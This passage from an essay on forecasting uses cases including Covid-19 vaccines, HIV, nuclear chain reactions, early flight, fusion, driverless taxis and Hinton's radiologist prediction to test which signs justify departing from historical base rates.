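McDonnell and colleagues gave each expert the historical figures and asked for adjustments, which is close to the procedure Tetlock recommends. The experts adjusted a lot, but their most likely lengths for the five stages still add up to 27 months. Even their 20th-percentile lengths, close to a best case, add up to 12 months, and Pfizer took 11. McAndrew and colleagues suggest that their own panel relied too much on the standard schedule.

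Forecasters also underestimated how well the vaccines would work. McDonnell and colleagues' experts expected an efficacy of about 61 percent. This also made the forecast dates later, because a trial needs more cases to establish a modest benefit than a large one. McDonnell and colleagues' model implied that, on average, 1.4 of the six vaccines in the American programme would win approval by September 2023. All six did, at least in Europe. They all used the spike protein, so their success depended mostly on the same fact about the virus, that antibodies against the spike protect people.

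Discounting optimistic vaccine timelines because they came from interested parties did not help. *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (Kane, Moyer and colleagues, 2022) found that the early-2021 date in news coverage had been more accurate than the experts' estimates, even though McDonnell and colleagues had warned that governments and vaccine companies had strong incentives to report progress. Interested parties were sometimes too optimistic, however. Moderna correctly said that it could have a vaccine for front-line workers in 2020, but researchers at Oxford thought theirs might be ready for emergency use by September, and Britain did not authorise it until 30 December.

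### Vaccines that failed

In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, announced that scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS and hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. She had some of the same reasons for hope as the optimists of 2020. Researchers had identified the virus and had made vaccines against many others, and the disease was a public emergency. More than 40 years later, no HIV vaccine has been approved. Thompson mentions one trial in which the vaccine made the disease worse and another with an efficacy of 30 percent.

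It was clear early in the pandemic that most people with Covid-19 recovered, which showed that the immune system could defeat the virus, while AIDS patients did not get better. HIV also mutates much faster. So the money and urgency that sped up the Covid-19 vaccines would have done little for an HIV vaccine in 1984, because delays between trials weren't the obstacle.

CureVac's Covid-19 vaccine closely resembled the successful ones from Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna. It also used mRNA and targeted the spike protein with the same two changes, and the company ran large trials while expanding production. In June 2021 CureVac reported an efficacy of 48 percent, and it later withdrew its application for approval. Causal reasoning could justify a forecast that some vaccine would arrive quickly, but it couldn't reliably identify which one, so there was good reason to fund several.

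### Nuclear power and flight

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". He had good grounds. Physicists split atoms by firing charged particles at them, but nuclei repel such particles, so few hit and the experiments used far more energy than they released.

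The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech the next day. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered in 1932, carry no charge and can reach a nucleus easily. Szilard realised that if an element released two neutrons for each one it absorbed, the reaction would spread by itself. He applied for a patent in 1934 but knew of no such element, and he searched for years without finding one. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty to give up the patent, which it held. That same month, chemists in Berlin found evidence that uranium splits. The first chain reaction ran in Chicago four years later.

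In 1933 Szilard had a sound mechanism for a nuclear chain reaction but no evidence that any element could sustain one. A careful forecaster might have given him a chance of a few percent, which was enough to justify the search and too high to dismiss the idea as moonshine. His success tells us little about how reliable such forecasts are, because physicists have proposed many mechanisms that needed a material nobody ever found. By the spring of 1939, experiments had shown that splitting uranium releases extra neutrons, so the same forecast depended much less on luck.

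The astronomer Simon Newcomb, who doubted that people would soon fly, also reasoned from causes. He argued in 1901 that doubling every dimension of a flying machine multiplies its wing area by four but its weight by eight, so a machine large enough to carry a person would be too heavy to fly. His geometry was correct, but he assumed that a large machine must have the same proportions as a small one. Designers could use lighter structures and fly faster.

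Wilbur Wright told engineers in Chicago in September 1901 that the main unsolved problem was balance and steering, and that the other difficulties were minor. He recalled in 1908 that he had told his brother Orville that same year that people would not fly for fifty years. In the winter of 1901 the brothers measured the lift of about 200 small wings in a wind tunnel, and in 1902 their new glider made hundreds of controlled flights. They still had to add an engine and propellers. The astronomer Simon Newcomb repeated his doubts about human flight in October 1903, two weeks after a government-funded machine built by Samuel Langley had fallen into the Potomac. The Wrights made their first powered flights on 17 December.

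Wilbur's own forecast in 1901 was badly wrong, but by the end of 1902 there were good grounds to predict flight within a few years. Few people knew enough about the glider to make that prediction, and Newcomb judged the whole field by its most famous failure.

### Fusion, driverless cars and radiologists

In August 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha opened a United Nations conference on atomic energy and predicted that scientists would learn to control fusion within two decades. Such speed had precedents. Physicists had built a reactor four years after discovering fission, and an American test in 1952 had shown that fusion could release enormous energy in a bomb. But nobody knew how to keep a gas stable at many millions of degrees. In January 1958 British scientists announced that a machine called ZETA had probably achieved fusion, but withdrew the claim within months.

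An American laser experiment in December 2022 released 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy after its lasers delivered 2.05 megajoules to the target, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. No fusion plant supplies electricity yet, 71 years after Bhabha's forecast.

In August 2016 Ford promised to have cars without steering wheels carrying taxi passengers by 2021. Google had reported that in about 424,000 miles of testing on California's public roads up to November 2015, its test drivers had taken over from its self-driving cars 341 times because of a fault or a safety concern. In Google's simulations, the car would have hit something in 13 of those cases if the driver had not taken over, or about once every 33,000 miles. American drivers have a police-reported crash about once every 500,000 miles. The comparison is rough because many small collisions go unreported, but it suggests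 that the cars needed to become many times safer.

Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving project, opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 and now sells them in several American cities. Ford shut down its self-driving venture in 2022. Driverless taxis arrived about when the optimists expected but spread much more slowly, and nearly all private cars still need a driver.

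Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, also mixed a forecast about a technology with one about its use. He said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years, though he added that it might take ten, according to the longer text in Inside Story. The economist Gans, who was in the room, separates that prediction from the advice to stop training. The prediction has held up better. AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, according to Knowable Magazine. But hospitals still want radiologists, whose average American salary was $571,000 in 2025 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The Mayo Clinic employs 55 percent more of them than in 2016 (Radiology Business, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*).

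Hinton drew a conclusion about a whole job from one task, reading images. Radiologists also advise other doctors, carry out procedures and take legal responsibility. An ageing population also needs more scans. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that government statisticians project 5 percent growth in radiology jobs from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations. Following Hinton's advice would have made the shortage of radiologists worse.

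### Testing five signs

Five things might have told a forecaster in advance which departures to trust:

- **Delay removed.** Someone had identified what usually caused delay or failure, and had dealt with it.
- **Demonstration.** A working example existed, even a limited one.
- **Known engineering.** The remaining steps were of a kind that people had completed before.
- **Proven method.** The way of reasoning had a record of success on similar questions.
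- **Early checks.** Results would come in before the deadline that could show whether the forecast was on course.

The table marks each case by what people knew at the date given.

| Forecast | Delay removed | Demonstration | Known engineering | Proven method | Early checks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccine within 18 months, mid-2020 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Right |
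| Powered flight within a few years, end of 1902 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Right |
| Nuclear chain reaction, 1933 | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Right |
| HIV vaccine within a few years, 1984 | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | Wrong |
| Controlled fusion by 1975, 1955 | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Wrong |
| Driverless taxis from Ford by 2021, 2016 | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Wrong |
| AI replaces radiologists by 2026, 2016 | No | Partly | No | No | Yes | Wrong |

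A working demonstration does not distinguish the forecasts that succeeded from those that failed. Ford's forecast failed despite having the most convincing demonstration, with prototypes already on public roads. A demonstration shows that something can happen once, under favourable conditions, but the failed forecasts mostly depended on making it reliable, cheap or widely used.

Early checks don't separate the right departures from the wrong ones either, because every case had some. Checks can still help correct a forecast, but only if the results bear on what was forecast. Three months of trial news moved the median date of McAndrew and colleagues' panel from May to January, and Google's mileage figures gave Ford's customers a reason for doubt five years before the deadline. Tests of how well AI reads scans, however, could not have shown whether hospitals would employ fewer radiologists.

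The best signs that a departure from the base rate was right were a removed cause of delay and known engineering. Both appear in the vaccine and flight forecasts and in none of the failures. Yudkowsky had them in mind when he pointed to engineers who could calculate a Moon landing from the known behaviour of parts. But the two signs always appear together in these cases, so the cases can't show which one matters. A proven method appears in nearly the same cases. The vaccine forecasters added up stages whose lengths researchers had measured, and the Wrights tested parts and calculated how the whole would perform. In the weighting formula, these are situations where the case estimate has a small error.

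Szilard's forecast is the exception. It came true even though neither of the two best signs was present, so a forecaster who used the signs as a strict filter would have wrongly sided with Rutherford. The signs are more useful for raising or lowering a probability, and even an unlikely forecast can justify some action, such as applying for a patent.

A forecast can fail even when these signs are present. By the late 1960s, engineers knew how to build a supersonic airliner, military jets had shown that supersonic flight was routine, and airlines had taken options on more than 70 Concordes. Only 14 entered airline service. Most airlines dropped their options as the costs, the noise and the limits on supersonic flight over land became clear. Known engineering is much stronger evidence that a machine will work than that people will buy it.

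Seven selected cases can't support a firm rule. If a sign with no predictive value appeared in two of them, the chance that both would be among the three correct forecasts is 1 in 7. With five such signs, independent of one another, the chance that at least one would appear only in correct forecasts is 54 percent.

The choice of cases adds to the problem. People remember the Wrights because they succeeded and Hinton's remark because it failed so publicly, but the table leaves out forgotten inventors whose plans had every sign and still failed. Whoever fills in the marks also knows the outcomes. In hindsight, the Wrights seem to have had only an engine and propellers left to add, but they had to work out their own theory of propellers. If they had crashed like Langley, their mark for "known engineering" might well be "no".

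A proper test would take forecasts from a list compiled before the outcomes were known and have people mark the signs using only documents from that time. If a sign raised the chance of success from 25 to 50 percent, researchers would need about 115 forecasts, half of them with the sign, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Kahn and Wiener's two lists from 1967 contain 125 forecasts.
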